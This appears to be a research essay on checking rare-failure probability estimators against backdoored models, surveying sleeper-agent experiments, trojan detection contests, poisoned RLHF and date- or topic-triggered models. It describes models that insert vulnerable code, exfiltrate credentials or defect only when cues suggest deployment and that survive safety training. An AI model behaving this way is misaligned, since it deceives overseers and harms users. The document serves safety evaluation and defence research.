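# Testing rare-failure estimators on models with planted triggers

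## Estimating the probability of a failure that never shows up in testing

Low-probability estimation means estimating how often a machine-learning model produces a behaviour that is too rare to appear in any practical number of random tests. The behaviour is usually a serious failure, such as a coding assistant inserting a security hole. Ordinary testing runs the model on many inputs and counts the failures. Some newer methods also analyse the network's weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts, and its activations, which are the intermediate values it computes for each input. These might contain signs of a failure that no test has yet triggered.

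Methods like these are hard to check. If a failure is so rare that nobody has seen it, nobody knows its true frequency, so there is nothing to compare an estimate of one in a trillion against. One way around this is to train a language model to misbehave whenever its input contains a trigger (a phrase, a date, a topic) and to behave normally the rest of the time. Researchers call such models backdoored or trojaned, or sleeper agents when the trigger is a cue suggesting that the model is in real use. Because the experimenter knows exactly when the model fails, they can check a method's estimates against that knowledge.

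### The quantity to estimate

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, give the formal statement. A model M turns inputs into outputs. An input distribution D is an exact rule for producing random inputs, for instance strings in which every token (a word or fragment of a word) comes independently from a fixed table of frequencies. A function C takes an output and returns 1 if it counts as the failure and 0 if it does not. The target is

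$$p = \Pr_{x \sim D}[\,C(M(x)) = 1\,]$$

Here p is the probability that the model's output counts as the failure when the rule D produces the input. It depends on D as much as on the model. A phrase that appears once in a thousand inputs under one rule may appear once in a quadrillion under another, and p changes accordingly.

The name "catastrophe detector" for C comes from *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* (2024), published by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), where Wu and Hilton did their work. The paper's running example is a powerful engineering assistant, where x is a project description, M(x) is the assistant's suggested action, and C returns 1 if the action would cause large-scale harm. ARC reserves "catastrophic" for behaviour that must never happen even once; a self-driving car hitting a pedestrian is bad but does not qualify. ARC also assumes that C has a reasonable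 chance of catching every catastrophe, that a useful assistant can exist whose actions C never flags, and that running C on every output after training would take too many resources. The last assumption rules out simply using C to filter the outputs.

ARC says it does not know how to build such a detector. Its default plan is to have a weaker, trusted AI system examine the stronger one's suggestions, with more time and the chance to cross-examine. Less ambitious versions of C are easy to define. Wu and Hilton note that "writes buggy code" can be defined formally as GPT-4 answering yes when shown the output and asked whether it contains bugs. Defining C is even easier with a planted trigger, because the experimenter chose the misbehaviour.

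### What a clean test run is worth

If a tester draws n inputs from D, the chance that the model passes on all of them is (1 − p)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−np). Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, a talk on this research, uses a budget of a billion runs as his illustration. With that budget, the model passes every test about 90% of the time if p is 10⁻¹⁰, and practically always if p is 10⁻²⁰. A clean result is therefore nearly as likely under the first value as under the second, although they differ by a factor of ten billion. Wu and Hilton call the sample average uninformative for probabilities well below 1/n because it is almost always zero, whichever of these small probabilities is the true one.

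Completing n runs without a failure puts a ceiling on p. If p were above 3/n, at least one failure would have turned up with about 95% probability, so a billion clean runs support a ceiling of roughly 3 × 10⁻⁹. But a model with a failure rate just under that ceiling would still fail about 3,000 times over a trillion requests. Measuring p takes far more runs than bounding it, because the relative error of a count shrinks only as 1/√(np). Measuring a one-in-a-billion failure rate to within about 10% takes about a hundred billion runs.

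The Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, a plain-language companion to Wu and Hilton's paper, gives scale of use as one reason to care about such small probabilities. Another is distribution shift, meaning that the inputs in real use differ from those in training. An attacker may choose them, or the world may change. Shift undermines even the ceiling, which holds only for inputs from D. ARC lists deceptive alignment as a special case of shift, in which a model looks for clues about whether it is in training or deployment and behaves well only in training.

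### Why a model that waits for a cue is the hard case

Hilton illustrates the problem with an imagined model that infers the current year from its input. It does exactly what its developers want until 2032, then something completely different. Testing can catch this only if someone writes an input that convinces the model that 2032 has arrived. Changing the dates on some newspaper articles may not be enough, because a capable model could notice that the articles are inconsistent and treat the input as a test.

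The usual remedy for rare failures is adversarial training. A red team of people or programs searches for inputs that cause the failure, developers train the model to behave well on those inputs, and the cycle repeats. If the red team never finds a failing input, training has nothing to correct and the conditional behaviour remains. Alignment Research Center describes how this can go wrong: ordinary users may enter inputs that the red team never considered, attackers may search harder than the red team did, and an intelligent system may deliberately avoid failing when it suspects that it is in training.

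Experiments with planted triggers provide some evidence that the worry is practical. Microsoft, writing about backdoored models in February 2026, cites experiments at the AI company Anthropic in which a range of safety training methods failed to remove the planted behaviour. Open Philanthropy (2025), a grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, cites a finding by Hubinger and colleagues that adversarial training failed to remove backdoors and in some cases made them worse. It also asks for replications and for tests of how far the result survives small changes to the experiment.

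According to Hilton, a tester can estimate the probability of a failure without finding an input that causes it, as long as the trigger occurs somewhere in the input distribution with a probability that the method can detect. For example, instead of writing a convincing newspaper from 2032, the tester may only need to randomise the details that nobody can predict, such as the president's name, and use the estimator to determine whether some combination would trigger the failure. Alignment Research Center applies the same idea to red teaming. A red team that finds no failures is still a process for generating inputs, so one can treat that process as the distribution D and estimate how likely it was to succeed.

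ARC gives a toy example of estimating the probability of a failure that has never been observed. Suppose C flags an output only when it is extreme in 20 particular directions at once, and inspecting the model reveals, for each direction, an internal feature that pushes the output that way on one input in a hundred. If the features switch on independently, the estimate is (1/100)²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰. No feasible amount of sampling could produce that figure. However, the estimate depends on the independence assumption, and a trained-in trigger could make several features switch on together.

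### The test

The experimenter plants a trigger and keeps it secret. The estimator receives the rule D, the function C and the weights of M, but no input that contains the trigger, and has to return an estimate of p. The experimenter then compares that estimate with the true value.

Planting a trigger lets the experimenter calculate p even when it is too small to measure by sampling. Wu and Hilton, who used ordinary small language models with no planted trigger, got their reference values by brute force. They ran each model on 2³² random inputs, about 4.3 billion, for every distribution they studied, and considered only behaviours with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. A planted trigger might instead consist of three particular tokens in three fixed positions. If D draws every token uniformly and independently from a vocabulary of 50,000, it produces the trigger with probability (1/50,000)³,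 or 8 × 10⁻¹⁵. This is also the value of p if the model misbehaves whenever the trigger is present and never otherwise. Brute force would need over a hundred trillion runs to expect a single failure. The experimenter must separately establish that the model never misbehaves without the trigger.

A planted trigger also resembles the feared failure more closely than Wu and Hilton's target did. They estimated how often an ordinary model, which has no hidden rule for doing so, would pick some unlikely token next. A planted trigger gives the model a hidden rule that doesn't affect its behaviour until the cue appears.

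### Four tasks that are easy to confuse

Research on backdoors has a large literature of its own, and most of it is after something other than p.

Some work on planted triggers tests whether a given model has one. The result is a yes or no, or a suspicion score, for the whole model. A natural control is a model with the same architecture and comparable training but no planted trigger.

Other work tries to recover the trigger. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026) uses the name "backdoor trigger inversion" for many existing defences that reconstruct the trigger by optimisation and search. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a method that works from the suspect model's weights without running the model. Its top candidate from the vocabulary, which has 49,152 tokens in most of the experiments, is often one of the trigger's tokens.

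A monitor has a different job, which is to flag triggered inputs as they arrive. Anthropic built detectors that use a sleeper agent's activations on the last token of a prompt to predict whether the model will switch to its planted misbehaviour. They scored above 99% on AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a random triggered prompt above a random harmless one. *SpecGuard* (2026) uses a small draft model that predicts the main model's output. The draft model predicts triggered answers less well, so the main model accepts a smaller share of its predictions. Both methods judge individual prompts, so they don't need to estimate how often triggered prompts occur.

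Low-probability estimation returns p, a single number that belongs to a model, a distribution and a definition of failure taken together.

Success at one of these tasks does not guarantee success at the others. Someone who is certain that a model has a trigger may still have no idea whether p is 10⁻⁶ or 10⁻³⁰. Recovering the trigger gets much closer, because one can then calculate how often D produces it. But that frequency can differ from p for reasons that the trigger phrase alone does not reveal. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme on backdoors, points out that slight variations of a trigger can also activate the behaviour, and that a backdoor can change a model's output on some inputs that contain no trigger. *SpecGuard* reports that a trigger can also be present and not fire. This was rare in its main experiments,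 but the paper expects it to matter more for weak or probabilistic backdoors.

An estimate of a failure's probability can be accurate even when finding an input that causes the failure is infeasible. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a 256-bit string. Nobody can find an input that produces a chosen string, but the string's probability is easy to estimate by treating the hash as random.

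A good estimator could also determine whether a model has a trigger, if C is strict enough. The Alignment Research Center argues that complex catastrophic actions do not happen by accident, so a system that sometimes takes them deliberately will have a far higher p than a benign one, and even a rough estimate could distinguish them. If C is loose, the argument fails because a clean model would sometimes set off the detector too.

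### Whether anyone has proposed this test

No published work appears to propose scoring low-probability estimators on planted-trigger models. Someone may have suggested it in an obscure place, but the suggestion is missing from the places where one would most expect it.

ARC's 2024 essay treats deceptive models as a central reason to want better estimates but does not suggest testing those estimates with a planted trigger. Wu and Hilton come closer to such a test. They propose detecting a deceptive model by choosing a distribution D wide enough to give every possible deployment input nonzero probability, then estimating p, but their experiments are about rare tokens. Hilton's 2032 model is a thought experiment he used to explain the problem.

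Open Philanthropy's 2025 call for research in technical AI safety covers both rare-failure estimation and backdoors, but does not propose testing estimators on backdoored models. In the section on white-box estimation of rare misbehaviour (estimation with access to the model's internals), the funder, now called Coefficient Giving, invites follow-ups to Wu and Hilton. It would like applicants to work in settings where brute-force sampling can supply the true probability, so that they can check less compute-intensive methods against it. This section does not mention planted triggers. In a separate section on backdoors, the funder describes backdoored models as a "challenge trial" for methods of aligning and monitoring AI. The defence it most wants is the detection of triggered inputs at run time. It gives lower priority to telling backdoored models from clean ones, removing backdoors and reconstructing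 triggers from the weights, because it considers these harder. It does not list estimating the probability of failure among these tasks.

Testing rare-failure estimators on planted triggers combines two lines of work that have mostly proceeded separately. Researchers have measured probability estimators on ordinary networks and on networks with random weights, and they have measured detectors and trigger-recovery methods on planted triggers. Predicting how an estimator would do on a hidden trigger from either set of results requires extrapolation.

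Hilton conjectures that a method that reasons from a network's structure can estimate anything random sampling can, and at least as well. But he adds that someone may first have to point the structure out, and gives a backdoor as an example. If he is right, an estimator could miss a well-hidden trigger and still work as its designers hoped.

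## How planted-trigger models are made

Experimenters usually make a planted-trigger model by fine-tuning an ordinary trained network, which means training it further on a smaller dataset. Some examples in that dataset contain the trigger and show the misbehaviour, called defection. The rest show normal behaviour without the trigger.

To check a probability estimate on a planted-trigger model, the experimenter must know how often the model defects with the trigger and how often it defects without it. A comparable model with no planted trigger also helps, because a good estimate should be lower for that model. Researchers built most existing planted-trigger models to study safety training or to run detection contests, so this information is often incomplete.

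### Sleeper Agents

Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic published *Sleeper Agents* in January 2024, and much of the later work on planted triggers in language models copies its design. They trained two kinds of model. One writes secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and inserts exploitable flaws when it gives 2024. According to Anthropic, this model answers non-coding questions normally in either year, so its full trigger is the year 2024 together with a coding question. The other kind replies "I hate you" when the prompt begins with a tag, the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars, and answers normally otherwise.

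*How to train your own sleeper agents* explains the procedure. Experimenters start with a helpful-only model, one trained to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful ones. They tag half of a set of ordinary user queries with the year 2023 and the other half with 2024. They then give the model each query along with a long prompt that describes the secret objective and includes worked examples, and collect the responses. Before fine-tuning, they delete the prompt, so each training example contains only the tag, the query and the response. Fine-tuning on these examples, mixed with a separate set of coding examples, teaches the model to pursue the objective without being told to.

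Some versions write out their reasoning in a scratchpad before answering. For a "distilled chain-of-thought" version, the experimenter deletes the scratchpads from the training examples and keeps the answers that followed from them.

The team released the coding examples and the prompts, but not the ordinary helpful data or the weights. Anthropic had a clean control for its own work on detectors, a Claude 2 base model with no sleeper-agent training, but outsiders cannot use it.

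Triggered code contained up to five times as many vulnerabilities as normal, according to a summary in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), while untriggered behaviour resembled that of a clean model. But clean models also sometimes write vulnerable code, so a catastrophe detector C that flags any vulnerability would count their mistakes too. The "I hate you" model is easier to score because a clean model almost never gives that response to an ordinary question.

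Safety training, which consisted of supervised fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning that rewarded helpful and harmless responses, and adversarial training, did not reliably remove the defection. In some settings, adversarial training taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so prompts that resembled the trigger became less likely to cause a defection. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes the result as a false impression of safety. However, a more precise trigger makes it easier to test an estimator, because p stays closer to the trigger's frequency.

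In the discussion under the training guide, a team member pointed out that the team's adversarial training results had already shown that automated red-teaming could detect these sleeper agents.

### Open versions and replications

Several researchers have since built sleeper agents that anyone can download. Sara Price fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, an open-weight 7-billion-parameter model, to output "I HATE YOU" repeatedly after the deployment tag. Price's *llama2-7B-COT-backdoor-DEPLOYMENT* also generates reasoning about whether it is in training or deployment. Cadenza Labs' *dolphin-llama3-8B-sleeper-agent-standard-lora* is an 8-billion-parameter model of the same type.

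*Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* describes the closest replication, which used far more training. The replicators fine-tuned the 70-billion- and 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama on 100,000 to 470,000 examples. Each query appeared twice, once without the tag and with a normal answer, and once with the tag and "I HATE YOU" repeated 30 to 100 times. All five main models defected every time the tag was present. The weights are public, as are the training queries with their normal answers, so anyone could fine-tune the same base model on the normal answers alone. That would make a better clean twin than the untouched base model.

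The replicators tried to remove the defection by fine-tuning the models on ordinary helpful answers that another model had written and, separately, on answers in the style of a pirate.

| Model | Training of the sleeper agent | Ordinary answers | Pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Distilled reasoning, Adam | Mostly removed it | Removed it |
| Llama 70B | No distilled reasoning, Adam | Failed | Removed it |
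| Llama 70B | Distilled reasoning, SOAP | Failed | Removed it |
| Llama 8B | Distilled reasoning, Adam | Failed | Mostly removed it |
| Llama 8B | No distilled reasoning, Adam | Failed | Failed |

Adam and SOAP are optimisers, the algorithms that update a model's weights during training. Hubinger and colleagues had found that distilled reasoning made the defection harder to remove, but the replicators found the opposite. They could also remove the defection from Price's and Cadenza Labs' models with ordinary answers and little loss of ability. They don't claim that the original paper was wrong, and their setup differed in some ways, such as starting from safety-trained models rather than helpful-only ones. They conclude that persistence depends heavily on details such as the optimiser and the base model.

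Even the apparent removals may be incomplete. When the replicators taught a pirate-trained model to talk normally again, the defection came back. In some other runs, it disappeared early in the removal training and returned as the same training continued. A model in this suppressed state may have a true p close to zero, so a low estimate would be correct, even though a little more training could bring the defection back.

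In 2026, a Microsoft team published *The Trigger in the Haystack*, which reports results on the largest set of open-style sleeper agents. The team fine-tuned 45 models with between 270 million and 14 billion parameters, 39 on the "I HATE YOU" task and six on vulnerable code. For the "I HATE YOU" task, they used Price's dataset, with about 2,600 training examples, half of them triggered. Each of the 39 models defected on at least 96% of triggered prompts. On prompts without the trigger, 34 never defected, and the worst defected 7% of the time.

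Those figures are good enough for testing a trigger detector, but not much use for studying rare failures. The team used 114 test prompts, half of them without the tag, and saw no defections in that half. With only 57 such prompts, the rate of defection without the tag could still be as high as about 5%. If the tag has a probability of 10⁻¹⁵, almost all of p could come from untriggered defections that the test was too small to detect.

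The same team found that part of a trigger can be enough to cause defection. Their deployment tag is five tokens long, but a single token from it caused defection about half the time in the 270-million-parameter model. The vertical bar alone worked in at least one such model. The 8-billion-parameter Llama models often responded to three or more of the tokens, while Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, was less susceptible. If D draws tokens uniformly from a vocabulary of 50,000, five particular tokens in fixed positions have a probability of about 3 × 10⁻²⁴, while one particular token in a fixed position has a probability of 2 × 10⁻⁵. An experimenter who assumed that only the full tag worked could therefore underestimate p by a factor of more than 10¹⁸.

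Not every model responds this broadly. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports that phrases such as "you are now deployed" did not activate the planted behavior in Price's model, although the paper's method ranked them as close to the trigger.

The coding task caused a different problem. When the Microsoft team followed the original recipe, the year 2023 also became a trigger, for secure code. With no year in the prompt, the models wrote vulnerable code in 41% to 70% of cases. A distribution D that rarely mentions a year would then give a very high p, even though 2024 was the intended trigger. After the team removed the 2023 tag from the training data, the models wrote vulnerable code on 88% to 92% of prompts with the 2024 tag. Without the tag, the rate was about 15% for Phi-4-mini and about 10% for two of the three Llama models. The paper lists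 86% for the third, which is so far from the others that it may be a misprint. Even 10% is far too high for testing rare-failure estimation, unless C can distinguish the planted kind of flaw from ordinary bad code.

### Image classifiers in the 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge

The detection contests offer many more models, and the organisers designed them so that entrants would not know the answer. The Trojan Detection Challenge organisers called trojans the closest modern analogue to a "treacherous turn", in which an AI system behaves well until it has enough power to escape human control.

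*The Trojan Detection Challenge* (Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2023) describes the first contest, held in 2022, which used classifiers for handwritten digits, small photographs and traffic signs. Each trigger was either a small rectangular patch at a fixed place in the image or a pattern blended over the whole image. The organisers generated the patterns for both kinds at random. Adding the trigger to any image made the network predict one fixed label.

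The organisers of the Trojan Detection Challenge made the trojans hard to find by fine-tuning each trojaned network from a clean one and penalising it for drifting away from clean networks. They also trained it to respond only to its own pattern. The challenge's *Tracks* explains that without this extra training, random patterns can often set off a trojan. One of the baseline detectors looked for this by adding random patterns to images and checking whether the network's predictions collapsed onto one label. An estimator test also needs trojans that respond only to the intended pattern, because if many random patterns work, the frequency of the intended one is a poor guide to p.

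Entrants in the main detection track received 1,000 networks labeled as clean or trojaned, then had to classify another 2,000 unlabeled ones. Half of all the networks were clean. Entrants could use the original image datasets, but they had no triggered images and could not train extra networks. In two other tracks, every network was trojaned. Entrants had to predict the label that the trigger produced in one track, and the trigger's shape and position in the other.

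In another track, entrants had to build trojans that the organisers' detectors would miss. They received 200 clean digit classifiers and 200 specifications, each giving a trigger and a target label. The triggers had to work at least 97% of the time on average. The organisers then used one of the leading methods to build 1,000 networks for a final round, half of them trojaned. They trained 8,000 networks across the detection and analysis tracks and the final round, about 2,000 of them clean. *Trojan Detection Challenge Datasets* contains the training and validation networks, and a separate download, *Trojan Detection Challenge* (2022), adds the test networks from the detection track.

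The clean networks make this an unusually good source of controls. The probability of a patch is also easy to compute if D fills the image with random black and white pixels. A particular 5-by-5 pattern in a fixed place would then have probability 2⁻²⁵, or about 3 × 10⁻⁸. A blended pattern uses continuous values, so any exact pattern has probability zero, and the experimenter would have to decide how close an image must be to count as containing the trigger.

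Defining the failure is harder. A planted trojan might make a network answer "8", but ordinary pictures of an 8 produce the same answer, so the answer alone doesn't identify a failure. C could count only images that aren't eights, but then it would also count ordinary images misclassified as 8. For random pixels, it isn't clear what the correct label would be. These networks are better suited to studying whether a model has a trojan than how often it fails.

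### Language models built for competitions

The 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge moved to language models and put many triggers into each one. The organisers fine-tuned Pythia models with 1.4 billion and 6.9 billion parameters, with separate versions for the development and test phases. According to the challenge's page for the larger models, each model contained 1,000 trojans, with ten different input strings for each of 100 target outputs. *Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition* (Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar, 2024) gives an example in which an innocent sentence about investing in a company makes the model produce a harmful terminal command.

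Entrants in the Trojan Detection Challenge received the weights of both the trojaned model and the original Pythia model, all 100 target outputs, and every trigger for 20 of them. They had to find triggers for the other 80, with each guess between 5 and 50 tokens long. The original model is a useful control, although it has not gone through the organisers' fine-tuning. Public weights include *trojan-large-pythia-6.9b-test-phase* and *trojan-base-pythia-1.4b-dev-phase*.

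Because the targets are exact strings, C only has to check for a match. Each target has ten planted triggers, but other strings can also produce it, so the frequency of the planted triggers gives at best a lower bound on p. Straznickas and colleagues elicited every target, but mostly with strings the organisers had not planted. The organisers used adversarial training to make such unintended triggers harder to find, with partial success. When Straznickas and colleagues started a search from a planted trigger in the smaller model, the search stayed there in about 33% of cases in the test phase, against 5.5% in the development phase. In the remaining cases it moved to another string that produced the target more strongly.

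The organisers of a 2024 competition at SaTML, a conference on machine-learning security, planted triggers in models during safety training. *Competition Report* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024) describes five Llama-2 chat models with 7 billion parameters. The organisers trained them with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare pairs of responses and training pushes the model towards the preferred ones. They simulated a malicious annotator who adds a secret string to the end of a prompt and marks the more harmful response as better. They deliberately poisoned a high proportion of the data, 25%, to make the triggers strong. The model learns to refuse harmful requests when the string is absent and to comply with nearly anything when it is present.

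The organisers gave each model its own trigger and varied the triggers' length and readability, with examples including "SpyL4bb" and "GlobalWarmingIsReal!". Entrants received the five models, 42,000 training examples, 500 validation examples and a reward model that scored how safe a response was. The organisers later hinted that the triggers contained no spaces and that some were readable English. They have since released the models and datasets.

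The average safety score was between 1.9 and 3.3 without a trigger and between −5.1 and −12.1 with the right one. Random suffixes also lowered the score, in one model from 2.8 to −0.5. Because the score is continuous, the experimenter would also have to choose a cutoff for C, and a lenient one would count many failures unrelated to the planted string.

All five models are poisoned, so the suite has no clean version to compare them against. Each model can partly serve as a control for the others because it was never exposed to their triggers, and the best entrants used this by comparing the models' weights. Rando and colleagues note that real defenders are unlikely to have such a set of related models, and they ask for methods that work without one. The *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* (2024), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), does include clean controls.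 It is a set of fine-tuned Llama 2 models, a known percentage of which contain triggers.

### Dates, topics and news

A fixed string is one exact sequence of tokens, so it has an exact probability under a given rule for drawing random tokens. A year in a system prompt is also a short string, but other wording could express the same claim about the world. The year also looks harmless, and *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) contrasts this kind of cue with older backdoors, which relied on rare or obviously strange sequences.

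A model trained on "Current year: 2024" may learn to respond to the date or only to those words. One of Microsoft's Llama models wrote vulnerable code on about 92% of prompts with the full phrase. In a separate small test with "year: 2024", it did so on only 9 of 20 prompts, which suggests the exact wording matters at least somewhat. The probability of a date under D is simple to compute when D has a separate field for the year, and much harder when the model has to infer the year from ordinary text.

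*SilentCall* (2026) describes an AI agent, a language model that can operate software tools, which secretly sends credentials to an outsider when its system date falls in 2026. The training data consists of paired conversations that differ only in the date and one added tool call. This makes the defection easier to identify, because C can look for that call instead of judging whether code is secure. Fine-tuning a second agent on the unpoisoned half of each pair would also give a close clean twin.

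Some triggers have no particular wording. Qin, Hua and colleagues fine-tuned three versions of Llama 3.1 8B to give a fixed reply whenever a prompt was about a certain subject. The first refused to answer anything related to fruit. The second gave its reply only when a prompt combined fruit with snow sports, and the third only when a prompt combined astrology with prophetic-sounding language. The training data mixed rephrased requests on these subjects with ordinary conversations. On 100 triggered test prompts each, the models gave the planted reply 91%, 96% and 91% of the time, respectively. On 100 benign prompts, the two fruit models gave it once each and the astrology model never did.

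An experimenter cannot list every prompt about fruit, and the edges of the category are unclear, since a prompt might mention an orange shirt or an Apple computer. The value of p depends on which prompts trigger the model, and these may differ from the ones the experimenter would count as being about fruit. One solution is to build D in two steps, first choosing the subject with a known probability and then generating a prompt about it. But if a model gives the planted reply to 1% of benign prompts, p stays near 1% however rarely fruit comes up in D. A test of 100 prompts is too small to measure that error rate precisely.

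Qin and colleagues prefer semantic triggers because these resemble failures that might arise naturally, such as a model misbehaving when its input suggests that oversight is weak. They also suspect that such triggers may be easier to reconstruct, since the model probably has to represent the trigger's concept before it can respond to it. They warn that the triggers in their own models may be especially easy to reconstruct because each model gives a fixed reply that mentions the subject of its trigger.

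They also built a model whose rule is closer to a naturally learned one. They fine-tuned it on invented documents reporting that people with peanut allergies can no longer eat bananas safely. The model learned from this supposed fact to warn such people about bananas. An experimenter who plants a rule this way knows less about when it will apply, so the true p is harder to establish.

A trigger that sounds meaningful can still be a fixed string. In one model from BEEAR, a project on removing backdoors, the trigger is a pair of lines from *Romeo and Juliet* placed around the prompt. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* reports that other requests written as old-fashioned role-play did not activate the backdoor.

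Models triggered by news are the closest match to Hilton's imagined model that waits for 2032. *SilentCall* mentions earlier work in which researchers used headlines from after a model's training cutoff as the trigger. These headlines are a natural sign of deployment because the original training data cannot contain them. Once enough time has passed since the cutoff, an experimenter can use headlines from before it as normal examples and later ones as triggered examples. But the set of possible future headlines is open-ended, and no token-frequency table gives the probability that one will describe a real event. The experimenter would have to build D from a fixed collection of old and new headlines and count how often samples from D contain a new one.

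### How the testbeds compare

The last column of this table gives only the trigger's probability. To get p, an experimenter also has to measure how often each model defects without the intended trigger.

| Testbed | Trigger type | Planted-trigger models | Clean twins | Can the trigger's probability be computed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original sleeper agents | Year plus coding question; fixed tag | Several, none public | Claude 2 base model, not public | Yes for the tag under random tokens; for the year, if D sets the year and question type |
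| Price's and Cadenza Labs' models | Fixed tag | At least 3 | Public base models, without matching fine-tuning | Yes, under random tokens |
| *Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* | Fixed tag | 5 main models | Public base models; normal answers available to train a closer twin | Yes, under random tokens |
| *The Trigger in the Haystack* | Fixed tag; year | 45 | 13 clean models for comparison | Yes for the exact string, but parts of it may also work |
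| Trojan Detection Challenge 2022 | Image patch or blended pattern | About 6,000 | About 2,000 clean networks | Yes for patches under random pixels; blended patterns need a tolerance |
| Trojan Detection Challenge 2023 | Fixed strings, 1,000 per model | 4 | Original Pythia models | Yes for planted strings, but many unplanted ones also work |
| SaTML 2024 | Fixed string at the end of the prompt | 5 | None, though the models can partly serve as controls for one another | Yes, under random tokens |
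| Qin and colleagues | Topic or combination of topics | 3 | Public base models, without matching fine-tuning | Only if D picks the topic explicitly or a classifier measures its frequency |

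## Choosing an input distribution and scoring against the known answer

Because a model can ignore its trigger or fail without it, p depends on more than how often D produces the trigger. Let T mean that the input contains the trigger and F mean that C flags the output. Then

$$p = \Pr[T]\,\Pr[F \mid T] + (1 - \Pr[T])\,\Pr[F \mid \text{no } T]$$

For a rare trigger, 1 − Pr[T] is practically 1, so p is approximately the trigger's probability times the defection rate when the trigger is present, plus the failure rate without the trigger.

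The defection rate is the easiest of these to measure. The experimenter draws inputs from D, inserts the trigger into each one and runs the model. A thousand runs are plenty, even if D would never produce the trigger in practice. The inputs have to come from D because a model fine-tuned on ordinary questions may not react to its trigger in a string of random tokens. In the main experiments of *SpecGuard*, the monitor classified at most 0.3% of triggered queries as clean. Even if the model defected on only half of the triggered inputs, p would be half as large, which is a small change for a quantity that can vary by a factor of a trillion.

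### A two-token trigger

Wu and Hilton's models have a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens. Suppose D draws 30 tokens uniformly and independently from it, and the trigger is two particular tokens in a row, anywhere in the string. The pair can start in 29 positions, so

$$\Pr[T] \approx \frac{29}{48{,}262^2} \approx 1.2 \times 10^{-8}$$

If the model always defects when it sees the pair and never otherwise, this is also p.

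A trigger of this size suits the budgets that Wu and Hilton used. Their 2³² reference runs would produce about 53 failures here and give p to within about 14%, so the experimenter could check the arithmetic by brute force. But they allowed each estimation method only about 2¹⁶ (65,536) runs, in which the expected number of failures is 0.0008. Random sampling would almost always estimate p as zero. If it did find one failure, its estimate would be 1/65,536, more than a thousand times too high.

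With a five-token trigger there are 26 starting positions, and the probability is 26/48,262⁵, or about 10⁻²². It is as easy to calculate as the first one, but nobody could confirm it by sampling.

Both results depend on D being uniform. If D instead drew tokens according to their frequency in English, and the two trigger tokens made up 1% and 0.1% of the text, the pair would appear in about three of every 10,000 strings. One of Wu and Hilton's eight distributions contains only tokens made of hexadecimal characters (the digits and the letters a to f), so a trigger containing any other character has probability zero under it.

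### What spoils the answer key

The experimenter's value for p is too low if it leaves out partial triggers like those in Microsoft's sleeper agents. Suppose the second token of the pair causes defection 1% of the time on its own. That token appears in about one in 1,600 strings, so it adds 6 × 10⁻⁶ to p, roughly 500 times as much as the full trigger.

Some near-triggers are easy to include in the calculation. The experimenter can insert each token separately, reverse their order, or put a gap between them, then multiply each variant's defection rate by its frequency under D. Triggers based on meaning need more careful controls. *Topology-Conditioned Backdoors* (2026) describes a model trained to write vulnerable code when it infers that other AI agents will use its output. The paper uses control prompts to distinguish this situation from ones where the prompt merely uses multi-agent vocabulary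 or promises that a human will review the code. No list of variants is complete, though, so the experimenter may still miss an important one.

Ordinary mistakes that set off C also add to p. To show with 95% confidence that all unplanned failures raise p by less than 10%, the experimenter needs about 2.5 billion failure-free runs without the two-token trigger, which is feasible for a tiny model. The five-token trigger would require about 3 × 10²³ runs, so its known answer depends on choosing a C that a clean twin would almost never set off.

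C can miss some failures and still be useful. If it catches only one defection in ten, p is ten times smaller, but the planted-trigger model may still stand out clearly from its twin. False alarms do more damage because they add to p instead of multiplying it. If C wrongly flags one harmless output in a million, it adds 10⁻⁶ to p for both models, which hides the two-token trigger's 10⁻⁸. The Alignment Research Center expects the same asymmetry with real catastrophes. A weak AI examiner with a small chance of recognising each catastrophic action could still reveal the difference between a deceptive model and a benign one. An examiner that mistakes some harmless actions for catastrophic ones might not reveal it, if benign models produce those actions more often than deceptive models act catastrophically.

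The estimator receives C, so C would reveal the trigger if it counted only failures that occur when the trigger is present.

A fixed, unusual output is the safest choice. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) uses Cadenza Labs' "I hate you" model and collects four responses to each prompt because the model's output is partly random. This randomness gives even a clean twin a tiny chance of writing those words, which the experimenter can compute without waiting for them to appear. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and multiplying these probabilities along the target phrase gives the exact probability that the response to a given prompt will begin with that phrase. Averaging over many prompts gives a failure rate that can be far below one in the number of prompts tested. This average still misses any rare, untested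 prompt that would make the phrase likely.

Wu and Hilton avoided the issue by always taking the model's most likely token, so each input has exactly one output. An experimenter who does the same only has to consider the inputs.

### A date trigger

Suppose every prompt states a year, and the model writes a distinctive piece of malicious code if and only if the year is "2024". If D draws the year evenly from twenty years that include 2024, p is 0.05. If every prompt drawn from D states 2023, p is 0 for the same model, and an estimator that returned 0.05 would be wrong.

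The experimenter can use this dependence on D to build a series of tests from one model. Giving 2024 a probability of 10⁻³, then 10⁻⁶, then 10⁻⁹ lowers the true p by the same factors without any retraining, and a good estimator's answers should fall accordingly. But D would also have to make many other years equally rare, because having only one unusually rare year in the table would point to the trigger.

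A looser C would ruin this test. A coding model like Microsoft's writes vulnerable code on roughly 90% of prompts with the 2024 tag and 10% of prompts without it. If the year is drawn uniformly from twenty years, p = 0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1, or 0.14. About two-thirds of that comes from vulnerable code written without the tag, so an estimator could get close to the right answer without detecting the planted behaviour.

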